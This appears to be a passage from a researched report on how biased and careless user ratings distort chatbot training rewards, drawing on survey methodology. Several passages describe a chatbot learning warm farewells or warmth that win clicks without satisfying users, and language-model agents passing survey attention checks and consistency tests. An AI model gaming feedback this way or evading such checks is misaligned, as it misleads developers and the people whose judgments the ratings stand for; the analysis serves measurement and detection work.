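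Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Braun had them classify legal material, not imitate survey respondents. An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues used survey-style questions, and Braun reports that the models' answers changed with the wording but not in a consistent direction. A developer who tested "Was this helpful?" on simulated users of this sort might get too many noes, even though real people would probably say yes too often.

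### Politeness towards computers

People tend to rate someone more favourably when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. For example, a customer is more likely to praise a haircut to the hairdresser than to a friend. Chatbots usually collect ratings in the same window as the conversation, so users may be polite to them too.

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants worked with a computer and then evaluated its performance on the same machine, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave higher and more uniform ratings. The result was the same in the first experiment, which used text, and the second, which used voice.

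The finding became a standard example for the theory that computers are social actors (CASA), which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text procedure with 132 people. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture and set a 12-question test. It marked the same eight questions correct for everyone and displayed praise for its own teaching, which made it clear what a polite answer would be. Participants then rated the session with 21 adjectives, either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room.

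In a 1994 version of the experiment, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 on both, and the ratings were no more uniform on the same computer than on the other. Heyselaar's sample of 132 was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the original, though it could have missed a small one.

Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to new technology, and that a talking computer was a novelty in the early 1990s. A simpler explanation is that the original result arose by chance, which can easily produce a large difference between groups of only ten people. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, so participants may have been equally polite on both machines.

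Experiments with other devices have given mixed results. In an experiment with 100 people from Schneider's 2022 thesis, *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, people rated a smart speaker better when they gave their ratings to the speaker itself than when they used a separate computer. The way they answered may also have differed, since people use smart speakers mainly by talking. *Media Equation Revisited* describes an experiment in which 63 people chatted for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized animated character. They rated Max better in one comparison, when Max asked the questions. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested the idea with robots, and their data did not support it. Heyselaar also cites a 2003 study of a text chatbot that found no such effect.

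None of these experiments used a chatbot built on a modern language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites the failed desktop replication but still predicts that people will treat such chatbots socially, because the technology is new and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer. The paper does not test this prediction for ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to please or appease an interviewer they took to be human than a computer interviewer, which suggests that people care more about the impression they make on a human.

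According to *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users thank chatbots more often as a conversation goes on, typically in their last message. Some of these users are surely pleased with the answer, and others are ending the conversation politely. If a developer counted every thank-you as praise, the reward would partly measure users' manners and when the conversation ended.

Politeness could distort training if users were more reluctant to mark down a warm, personal reply than a dry one of equal quality. The chatbot would then learn to be warm partly because warmth discourages criticism. The experiments above varied where people answered but not the style of the reply, so they don't show whether this happens.

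### Generous and strict raters

Some people give five stars unless something goes wrong, while others save five stars for the best meal of the year. A stable habit of this kind is a response style. A simple model of it treats the rating that user $u$ gives reply $j$ as

$$R_{uj} = b_u + s_u q_j + \varepsilon_{uj}$$

Here $q_j$ is the quality of the reply, $b_u$ is the user's baseline, $s_u$ is her sensitivity to quality, and $\varepsilon_{uj}$ is random error. A generous user has a high baseline. A user who gives nearly everything the same mark has a sensitivity close to zero. The baseline works much like the format effect $M$ in the model that Saris and colleagues used.

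Such habits are fairly stable over months but less stable over years. According to Krosnick's figures, people's tendency to acquiesce correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, 0.67 after four months and only about 0.35 after four years. A temporary component, like a mood, also makes answers given close together more alike.

When one user rates two replies, subtracting her second rating from her first gives

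$$R_{u1} - R_{u2} = s_u(q_1 - q_2) + (\varepsilon_{u1} - \varepsilon_{u2})$$

Comparing two replies removes a user's baseline but not the effect of her sensitivity. As long as her sensitivity is positive, she will tend to choose the better reply, though less reliably if it is low. In the Bradley-Terry model, if one reply is one point better in quality, a user with a sensitivity of 2 would choose it about 88 per cent of the time, and a user with a sensitivity of 0.5 about 62 per cent of the time.

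Survey results support using comparisons. Krosnick reports that ranking items gives more reliable and valid data than rating them one by one. Much of the difference comes from respondents who give everything the same rating. In one study, removing those respondents made ratings as valid as rankings.

With single marks, each reply comes from a different conversation and usually has a different rater. If user $u$ rates reply 1 and user $v$ rates reply 2, the difference is

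$$R_{u1} - R_{v2} = (b_u - b_v) + s_u q_1 - s_v q_2 + (\varepsilon_{u1} - \varepsilon_{v2})$$

The result now includes the gap between the two baselines. If replies were randomly assigned to users, generous and strict users would balance out over many ratings, and the gap would only add random error. But chatbot users choose their own topics, and generous users may cluster in some of them.

Suppose generous users have a baseline of 4, strict users have a baseline of 2, and everyone has a sensitivity of 0.5. Eight in ten people who rate recipes are generous, compared with two in ten of those who rate tax advice.

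| | Recipes | Tax advice |
|---|---|---|
| True quality of the replies | 6 | 8 |
| Average baseline of the raters | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Average rating | 6.6 | 6.4 |

The tax advice is better but gets the lower rating, and collecting more ratings would not change that. Differences between topics in real data, such as those in Meta's hearts, could therefore come from differences between users as well as between replies.

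This need not harm training, because the chatbot chooses among possible replies to one prompt, and a bonus that every recipe reply receives doesn't change how those replies rank. It can do harm if the reward model attributes the bonus to some feature of the replies. If recipe replies are usually chatty, the model may learn to associate chattiness with high ratings and score a chatty answer about tax above a better plain one. The same could happen within a topic if friendly users who rate generously write in a way that draws friendlier replies.

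A developer could try to remove the baseline by subtracting each user's average rating from that user's individual ratings. That requires several ratings from the same person, which is a lot to expect when users rate so few replies. The average would also depend on which replies each user happened to receive. Someone who had received mostly good replies would look generous, and the correction would wrongly lower the ratings of those replies.

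## Who rates a reply, and when

Most chatbot replies never receive a rating. Users choose whether and when to rate, so the ratings developers collect can have nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't on the thing being measured.

### Response rates and bias

Suppose each person has some probability $p$ of answering a survey and would give the answer $Y$. The average of the answers received then misses the true average by about

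$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, Y)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean chance of answering. The covariance measures how far $p$ and $Y$ rise and fall together. If they are unrelated it is zero, and even a very low response rate does no harm.

Suppose half of a town's residents are satisfied with the buses, and 30 per cent of them return the council's questionnaire, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The mean chance of answering is 0.2 and its covariance with satisfaction is 0.05, so the bias is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and the council reports 75 per cent satisfaction. A reminder that doubled both groups' chances of answering would double the response rate but leave reported satisfaction at 75 per cent. If the reminder instead raised only the satisfied residents' chance, to 50 per cent, the response rate would rise from 20 to 30 per cent and reported satisfaction to 83 per cent.

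Real surveys follow the same pattern. In 2008 Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 studies that had some way of learning about the people who did not answer. They found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias, according to a review by the US National Academies. In an earlier analysis of 30 studies, Groves had found that response rates accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in bias. Under the formula, bias can differ between questions in the same survey because each question has its own covariance, even though they share one response rate.

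A developer who makes the thumbs buttons larger may therefore collect many more ratings without making them more representative.

### A million ratings worth forty

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, turned this formula into an exact identity for any single data set. Let $R=1$ for each person whose answer is on record and $R=0$ for everyone else, and let $f$ be the share of the population on record. The error of the average is $\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)/f$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

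$$\bar Y_{\text{recorded}} - \bar Y_{\text{all}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being on record and the answer, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the whole population. A random sample of $m$ people has a typical error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Setting the two errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

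$$m \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Suppose users rate one message in a thousand, about the rate at which Meta AI's users give hearts, and the correlation between leaving a rating and satisfaction is 0.005. Then $m = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 40{,}000 \approx 40$. A million ratings from a billion messages would estimate average satisfaction about as well as asking 40 users at random.

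At such a low response rate, even a correlation of 0.005 between satisfaction and rating is not negligible. If half of all messages satisfy the user, it means that satisfied users rate 1.16 messages in a thousand and dissatisfied users 0.84. The developer would find 58 per cent satisfaction instead of the true 50 per cent, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. Even if only satisfied users ever rated, the correlation would be just 0.032.

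The value 0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of a large survey of American voters with the result of the 2016 presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample. He could calculate this correlation only because the election revealed the true figure. The answers contain no direct information about the correlation, since everyone in the data answered. The correlation for a chatbot's ratings could be higher or lower.

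In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues applied the identity to surveys from early 2021, using official vaccination counts as the benchmark. About 250,000 Facebook users a week answered one survey, and by mid-May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high, and an Axios-Ipsos online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was 4 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was only as accurate as one would expect from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

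Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys the researchers checked also missed the benchmark, so small surveys are not automatically better. The Ipsos panel did well because it recruited people from a list of postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to those who had none at home.

A training reward depends more on rankings than on averages, so the researchers' comparison of US states is relevant here. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states by vaccination agreed poorly with the official ranking, with a correlation of 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings. By May the correlation was 0.78, although the survey overestimated the states' figures by at least as much as before. A biased sample can therefore get a ranking mostly right or badly wrong, and the size of its average error does not show which.

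### When selection changes the order of replies

Let $q$ be the share of users whom a reply satisfies. Let $u$ be the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs up, and $d$ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs down. The developer can count thumbs up per message, which gives $q \times u$. Alternatively, she can look only at the ratings and compare thumbs up with thumbs down:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{u}{d}$$

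If $u$ and $d$ are the same for every reply, both methods rank the replies correctly, however much $u$ and $d$ differ. Suppose dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones. A reply that satisfies 80 per cent of users would get 29 per cent thumbs up among its ratings, and one that satisfies 60 per cent would get 13 per cent. The better reply still ranks first, although both figures are far below the true satisfaction rates.

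The order can change when the reply affects who clicks. Suppose reply A satisfies 80 per cent of users, and 0.1 per cent of those satisfied users click thumbs up. Reply B satisfies only 60 per cent, but it ends with a warm farewell that doubles the share of satisfied users who click thumbs up. For both replies, 0.2 per cent of dissatisfied users click thumbs down.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
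| Users satisfied | 80% | 60% |
| Thumbs up per million messages | 800 | 1,200 |
| Thumbs down per million messages | 400 | 800 |
| Thumbs up as a share of messages | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Thumbs up as a share of ratings | 67% | 60% |

B, the worse reply, gets more thumbs up per message than A. A much weaker effect would have been enough, since B overtakes A once its farewell makes satisfied users over a third more likely to click. A still has the higher share of thumbs up among its ratings, and would keep that lead until the farewell made satisfied users about 2.7 times as likely to click. But this measure fails if the farewell also makes people reluctant to complain. If it halved B's thumbs down, 75 per cent of B's ratings would be thumbs up, a higher share than A's.

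A reward model like Meta's, trained to separate messages with a heart from those without, learns how often messages get hearts. It therefore rewards whatever makes people click as well as whatever satisfies them, and Han and colleagues note that users often give a heart to close a conversation. A developer who collects both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could train only on rated replies, which would bring the reward closer to the share of ratings that are positive. But this would discard nearly all the conversations, and a similar omission biased the Alexa chatbot's reward model.

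### Self-selection in online reviews

Online shops have collected voluntary ratings for much longer than chatbot companies. The ratings of a typical product on Amazon form a J, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (Hu, Zhang and Pavlou, 2009) proposes two causes. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so many potential critics never buy the product or review it. Buyers who are delighted or angry are also more likely to write a review than those with moderate views. When the researchers had everyone in a group rate the same product, the ratings clustered around the middle.

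Both causes could affect chatbots. People who dislike a chatbot's manner may stop using it, and users who find a reply adequate have little reason to rate it. A user with a moderate opinion can give three stars out of five, but when the only options are thumbs up and thumbs down, the nearest equivalent is not rating the reply.

Average ratings on some sites also rise over time without a matching rise in quality. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online marketplace for freelance work. Employers' public ratings of freelancers rose over the years, but their private ratings, which freelancers could not see, did not rise with them. The researchers' explanation is that employers do not want to damage a freelancer's prospects, and that each generous rating makes an ordinary one look worse.

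This pressure is probably weaker for chatbots, because no freelancer loses work over a thumbs down. Scores could still rise if dissatisfied users leave. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 40 leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although no reply has improved. A developer who mistakes that rise for success might keep whatever drove people away.

### Which chatbot users leave ratings

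Published figures on how often users rate replies come from very different products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 programmers who used a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and the ratings came from about 2 per cent of conversations. That is six times the rate of hearts on Meta AI, but the Cider Chat ratings included thumbs down and its users were programmers at work.

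Less is known about who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76 per cent said they had used the thumbs buttons. Over half of those said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. These are far above the rates in product logs, partly because the survey had its own selection problem. It recruited through the researchers' social media accounts, AI forums and a paid panel, and it screened panel members with a question about giving feedback. Three-quarters of respondents were under 35, and 63 per cent engaged with AI topics at least weekly.

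The survey suggests that feedback buttons appeal more to frequent users who know something about AI. Among people who wrote comments, the most common main motive was to "contribute to AI development", which a casual user is less likely to share. About a third of the 78 people who had never given feedback did not know they could, which was the most common reason. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products and found that the tools were often hard to locate.

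If raters differ from other users in what they like, the reply with the best ratings can differ from the one that satisfies the most users, even when the reply has no effect on whether a user rates it. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are experts and half are beginners. A terse reply satisfies 90 per cent of experts and 50 per cent of beginners, or 70 per cent overall. A fuller reply satisfies 70 per cent of experts and 80 per cent of beginners, or 75 per cent overall. If experts are four times as likely to rate, satisfaction among raters is 82 per cent for the terse reply and 72 per cent for the fuller one. Training on these ratings would then make the chatbot terser for everyone.

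Raters also choose when to respond. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined the corrections, complaints and thanks that users wrote in their own messages in two public collections of conversations. Users' later messages often contained negative feedback, and positive feedback was rare. One likely reason is that users leave after a good answer but stay to complain about a bad one. If so, hearts given at the end of a chat would make a chatbot look better than complaints written during it would.

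Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations users submitted with feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for such distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers say a shift in who gives feedback could be part of the reason. They also note that users choose whether to give feedback, and that the resulting sample may over-represent very good and very bad conversations.

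*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, used two sets of Copilot conversations. One was a random sample of about 100,000, and the other was another 100,000 drawn from conversations with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers used the random set to describe what people do with the chatbot and the rated set only for the ratings. The description of use therefore doesn't depend on who chose to rate, but the measure of success still does.

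### Weighting, follow-up and random requests

Pollsters usually try to correct for nonresponse by weighting. If young people make up 10 per cent of the answers but 20 per cent of the population, each young person's answer counts double. This works if the young people who answered resemble those who did not. In the example of experts and beginners, weighting the two groups equally would restore the right order if the developer could tell them apart.

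Weighting did not fully correct the vaccine surveys. The Census Bureau weighted its survey by education, race, age and sex and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted the Ipsos panel using only age and gender, the main traits used to weight the Facebook survey. The panel's estimate was then 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from recruitment.

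In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested weighting on simulated chatbot ratings. They took about 10,000 replies that GPT-4 had already scored, counted 62 per cent as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one. The raw ratings gave an estimate of 26 per cent good replies. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to 38 per cent, still about 25 points too low, because unhappy users were also over-represented within each topic.

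We cannot tell from clicks alone how large that over-representation is. Suppose a million messages receive 1,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down. This could happen if half the users are satisfied and everyone clicks at the same rate, or if 80 per cent are satisfied and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click. Morandi and Viswanathan describe this mathematically as having two equations for three unknowns in each topic.

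They closed the gap by assuming in advance that users typically rate 7 per cent of good replies and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. This brought the estimate to 55 per cent, with a plausible range from 38 to 72 per cent. But when they simulated users who rated good and bad replies equally often, the same assumption produced an error of 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by 2.5. The correction therefore depends on how accurate the assumption is, and a developer would need other evidence to choose it.

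Survey researchers get such evidence by following up people who did not answer, often by telephone, and asking them a few of the questions. A chatbot could randomly select users who had just read a reply without rating it and ask whether the reply solved their problem. In the example with 1,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, a few hundred answers would show whether satisfaction was closer to 50 or 80 per cent. When 998 of every thousand messages have no rating, following up nonrespondents is almost the same as surveying all users.

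The simplest method is therefore to choose messages at random and ask users to rate them. A thousand answers would give a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 15 points for the million voluntary ratings, which are only as accurate as a random sample of 40. People can still ignore the request, so the bias formula still applies. If half of users are satisfied, and 22 per cent of them respond compared with 18 per cent of the rest, the developer will measure satisfaction at 55 per cent. The request also has to be easy to dismiss.

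Random requests for ratings yield too few answers to label every reply, but they can be used to test whether a feature such as a warm farewell attracts clicks without satisfying people. If 80 per cent of people are satisfied with one kind of reply and 60 per cent with the other, about 80 answers for each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the shares are 80 and 78 per cent, about 6,500 answers for each would be needed.

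The answers can also correct the voluntary ratings. If satisfied users click on 0.1 per cent of plain replies and 0.2 per cent of replies with a farewell, the developer can divide each reply's voluntary rating by the matching click rate. Reply A's 0.08 per cent then becomes an estimated 80 per cent of users satisfied, and reply B's 0.12 per cent becomes 60 per cent. This removes the farewell's advantage, but only because she thought to measure it. Training may lead the model to use other features that attract clicks before she has identified them.

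## Detecting careless answers in surveys and in one-click ratings

Asking randomly chosen users for ratings reduces the bias that comes from who responds, but some respondents will still click without thinking. Survey researchers call this careless responding, which overlaps with strong satisficing, and have developed several tests for it.

In 2012, Meade and Craig tried several of these tests on undergraduates who completed a long online questionnaire for course credit. They identified about 10 to 12 per cent of the students as careless. Different tests were needed to catch those who answered more or less at random and those who were careless in other ways. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) cites the same study for a range of 5 to 15 per cent, and adds that far more people may be careless for part of a survey.

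Careless answers can shift results as well as add noise. Bowling and colleagues give the example of job satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people like their jobs and answer above 4, while careless answers average about 4. If attentive workers average 5.5 and one worker in ten is careless, the survey average will be 5.35. Carelessness can also make two unrelated questions look related. If attentive people score high on both and careless people score in the middle on both, answers to the two questions will be correlated.

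### Attention checks

An attention check is a question with one right answer, which anyone who reads it should get. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, used a page that looked like a question about sports. The instructions were to ignore the list of sports and click on the title. Of 213 participants at New York University, 46 per cent failed.

Those people had already answered a question about how much they would pay for a cold soda on a hot beach. Half read that a friend would buy it from a run-down grocery store, and the other half read that it would come from a fancy resort. People who later passed the check offered an average of $2.05 for the store's soda and $3.04 for the resort's. Among people who failed, offers did not differ significantly between the store and the resort, and they varied so widely that the effect disappeared in the full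 sample.

Shorter checks tell people to select a particular answer, or include a statement that nobody could truthfully agree with, such as "I work 14 months in a year". Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale has a one in five chance of passing one check of the first kind, but less than a one in a hundred chance of passing three. Bowling and colleagues therefore recommend spreading several checks through a questionnaire, although each one makes it longer.

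People can fail a check without being careless. *More than just noise* cites a study in which about 61 per cent of those who failed such an instruction said they had noticed it, so they may have misunderstood it or refused to follow it. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, add that odd questions can confuse careful respondents and make them less willing to cooperate.

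The evidence for checks hidden in long instructions is weaker than their popularity suggests. In two samples totalling 762 people, *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2024) found that the checks agreed poorly with other measures of carelessness and added nothing to them. The paper advises against using the checks to screen respondents. The agreement may be poor because people skip long instructions but still read the questions.

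### Speed, repetition and contradiction

Other tests use only the answers and the time people took to give them. The simplest sets a minimum time, and a common rule flags any page completed in an average of less than two seconds per question. Goldammer and colleagues report that response times separated careful from careless respondents well in earlier experiments. But the rule misses anyone who clicks through a page and then pauses to check a phone before moving on. Timing the whole survey is even less precise, because one long break can make up for the time saved by rushing many answers.

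Researchers can also count how many times in a row a person gives the same answer. This test needs a series of questions that should draw different answers, such as statements and their opposites, or questions on separate topics. A single different answer breaks the run, so some researchers measure how much a person's answers vary instead. If someone answers "1" on 19 questions and "2" on the twentieth, the standard deviation of their answers is only 0.22. Neither measure catches people who click at random, because their answers vary widely.

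Pairs of questions can catch random clicking. Careful people give similar answers to similar statements and opposite answers to opposite ones. With enough pairs, a researcher can calculate how consistent each person's answers are. Similar pairs alone won't catch someone who marks everything 4, because those answers match perfectly. A person who agrees with both a statement and its opposite may be careless or may have a habit of agreeing, and the researcher can't tell which from the answers to these pairs.

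The last group of tests compares each person with everyone else. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how answers normally go together. Take two questions, one about liking a job and one about planning to stay in it. Write $x$ and $y$ for a person's answers, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two questions. The squared distance is

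$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 2\rho xy}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the correlation is 0.8, someone one standard deviation above average on both questions has a $D^2$ of about 1.1, while someone one above on the first and one below on the second has a $D^2$ of 10. The individual answers are equally ordinary in both cases, but the second combination is rare. It might come from random clicking, or from a person who loves her job and is about to move abroad. A careless person who always picks the middle option can look typical.

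Goldammer and colleagues also warn about how researchers evaluate these tests. They cite an earlier experiment in which detection rates were much lower for careless answers from real people than for computer-generated random answers.

### What happens when researchers drop people who fail

Removing careless people would be harmless if they were a random part of the sample. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested a related worry, that people who fail checks might think differently from those who pass. In a second experiment with 144 people, they put the check first and made everyone who failed try again until they passed. The 50 people who had failed at first then offered $2.13 for the store's soda and $3.23 for the resort's, compared with $2.02 and $2.96 among those who had passed the first time. On this question, people who failed gave much the same answers as the others once they had to read.

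Some groups fail attention checks more often than others. In 2014, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found that passing was related to politically relevant characteristics, so excluding people who fail limits how far the results generalize. Suppose a sample is half young and half old, and 60 per cent of the young people pass a check compared with 90 per cent of the old. After the exclusions, 60 per cent of the remaining people are old. If the two groups disagree about the topic, removing the careless answers introduces nonresponse bias.

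Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several attention checks and reporting results separately for different levels of attention, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on whom the researcher removed. Researchers can also try to prevent carelessness. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*, some kinds became less common when researchers warned people about the consequences or promised them feedback on the quality of their answers.

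### Language models that answer surveys

All these tests depend on coherent answers coming from an attentive person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completed online surveys on its own using a language model. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also kept a record of its earlier answers and an invented personal background, which made its answers consistent, and this consistency defeats tests based on contradiction.

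It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that most people passed and many agents failed. The best one checked for unnatural typing and pasting. Others used instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read, or questions that a language model can answer but hardly any person can.

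Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share who failed ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific, a survey recruitment company, to 41 per cent on a service using Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some of these failures may have come from people who looked up or pasted answers. One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

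A study funded by Prolific had more reassuring results. It flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the outcome and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the threat. Both sets of measurements suggest that the problem varies greatly between platforms, and Mechanical Turk had the worst results in both.

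Users aren't paid to rate chatbots, so the usual reason to automate ratings is missing, though someone could still automate them to influence a model. The typing test would also need changing, because chatbot users paste in code, emails and documents for ordinary reasons.

### Applying the tests to a thumbs up

The survey tests mostly need many answers from one person in one sitting. A thumbs up provides one answer.

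| Test | What it needs | What happens with a single thumbs up |
|---|---|---|
| Attention check | A planted question with one right answer | The developer would have to plant a bad reply, which could mislead the user |
| Response time | A minimum time for a sincere answer | The minimum depends on the reply, and a glance may be enough |
| Identical marks | A run of questions that should draw different answers | There is only one mark |
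| Contradictory pairs | Two questions about the same thing | There is no second question |
| Outlier statistics | A pattern of answers to compare with other people's | One click has no pattern |

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, similarly argue that standard checks on paid labelling are hard to apply to chatbot users. An employer can mix in examples with known answers, or show the same example twice to see whether the worker gives the same answer. A chatbot company doesn't choose what its users ask, can't require them to rate anything again, and can't withhold payment from careless users.

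Response time looks like the easiest test to carry over, since the developer knows when each reply appeared and when the user clicked. The 900-word explanation of a slow database query takes nearly four minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a thumbs up after five seconds can't be a judgement of the whole explanation. But five seconds is enough to see that an email is now shorter, or that the explanation is about the wrong database. A fixed limit would remove some of the clearest ratings along with the careless ones. It would also remove more ratings of long replies than of short ones, changing which replies the developer learns about.

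A better approach would be to compare quick and slow clicks on replies of similar length and purpose, and see which better predict later complaints. Quick clicks may be just as good, as the quick labels in the Setswana study seemed to be.

### What a developer can use instead

A developer can check a user's past ratings for signs of carelessness, though most users have few. At the rate Meta AI users give hearts, someone who receives ten replies a day would give one about every 100 days. A record of only thumbs up is also hard to interpret, because the user may click indiscriminately or only when she is pleased.

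Choices between two replies allow a stricter test. If the developer places the replies left and right at random, a user who judges by quality should choose each side about half the time, and has about a one in 5,000 chance of choosing the left reply at least 18 times out of 20. Among a million such users, though, about 200 would do so by luck.

Comparing a rating with other people's ratings of similar replies can also help detect carelessness. If nearly everyone else disliked replies that recommended deleting a database index, a thumbs up for another such reply is suspicious. But this outlier test penalises unusual opinions as well as carelessness. If beginners outnumber experts, an expert who spots a fault that beginners miss will look like a poor rater.

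The user's next message is the closest substitute for a second survey question. Suppose she gives the database explanation a thumbs up and then writes that the new query returns the wrong rows. She may have clicked carelessly, or she may have liked the explanation and found the fault when she ran the query. Either way, the thumbs up is poor evidence that the reply worked. But many users leave without writing again, so developers can check ratings this way only in conversations that continue.

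### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. Their motivating example was medical records, because clinicians sometimes record different things about the same patient. The method uses agreement between observers to estimate the correct answers and the observers' reliability together.

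Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each mark the same ten replies as good or bad. They all agree on four. Carl disagrees with the other two on four, Ana on one and Ben on one. A simplified version of the method gives each person a single accuracy and assumes that good and bad replies are equally common. (The full version estimates separate error rates for good and bad replies.) It then repeats two steps:

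1. Estimate how likely each reply is to be good, giving more weight to accurate raters.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they match those estimates.

The majority vote provides a starting point. Ana and Ben each match it nine times out of ten and Carl six times, so their first accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Now take the reply on which Ana disagreed. The odds that Ben and Carl were right are

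$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.5$$

which is a probability of 60 per cent. Ana and Ben cancel out, leaving only Carl's weak vote. Where Carl disagreed, the odds that Ana and Ben were right are $9 \times 9 \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 54$, or about 98 per cent.

Carl's accuracy drops to 0.52 when these probabilities replace the plain majority. After further rounds, it falls to 0.50, while Ana's and Ben's settle at about 0.89. Carl had matched the majority six times partly because his own vote created two of those majorities. On the eight replies where Ana and Ben agreed, he sided with them four times, the number expected by chance.

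This conclusion assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently. If Ana and Ben both marked any confident reply as good while Carl checked the facts, their marks could be the same as before, and the method would again rate Ana and Ben as reliable and Carl as guessing at random. It detects random error well but can rate people as reliable because they share a systematic one. It also has to assume that raters are right more often than not, since the same marks would also be consistent with everyone usually being wrong.

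Chatbot ratings pose a more basic problem for the method because each reply normally has only one reader, whereas Ana, Ben and Carl all judged the same replies.

### Early attempts with public chatbots

In 2020, Liang, Zou and Yu looked for agreement between similar conversations instead. They used ratings from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which members of the public talked to university teams' chatbots and scored the conversation from 1 to 5. Because people used the scale so differently, they trained a model to predict which of two conversations was better. During training, they compared each conversation with the ones most similar to it and removed examples that seemed to make the model's predictions worse. The final model picked the better conversation 89.2 per cent of the time. This cleaning step can't easily distinguish a careless score from an honest one that few people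 share.

In a 2022 paper from Meta, Ju, Xu and colleagues compared ways to handle trolls, users who deliberately give a chatbot bad examples or false feedback. Some methods judged each example separately, while others judged the user across several examples. Judging the user usually worked best, because a troll tends to misbehave more than once. The results were similar on conversations from a chatbot in public use. Meta later trained BlenderBot 3x, released in 2023, on public conversations, using techniques meant to favour helpful users over those trying to trick it. Judging the user works poorly for someone who has left only one rating, and a determined troll can open a new account.

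### Comparing replies from two different models

Cai and Li estimate users' reliability without having several people rate the same reply. When a chatbot asks a user to choose between two replies, they propose taking one from a stronger model and the other from a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while users who click at random should choose it half the time. Both replies usually come from the same model, so nobody can predict which will be better.

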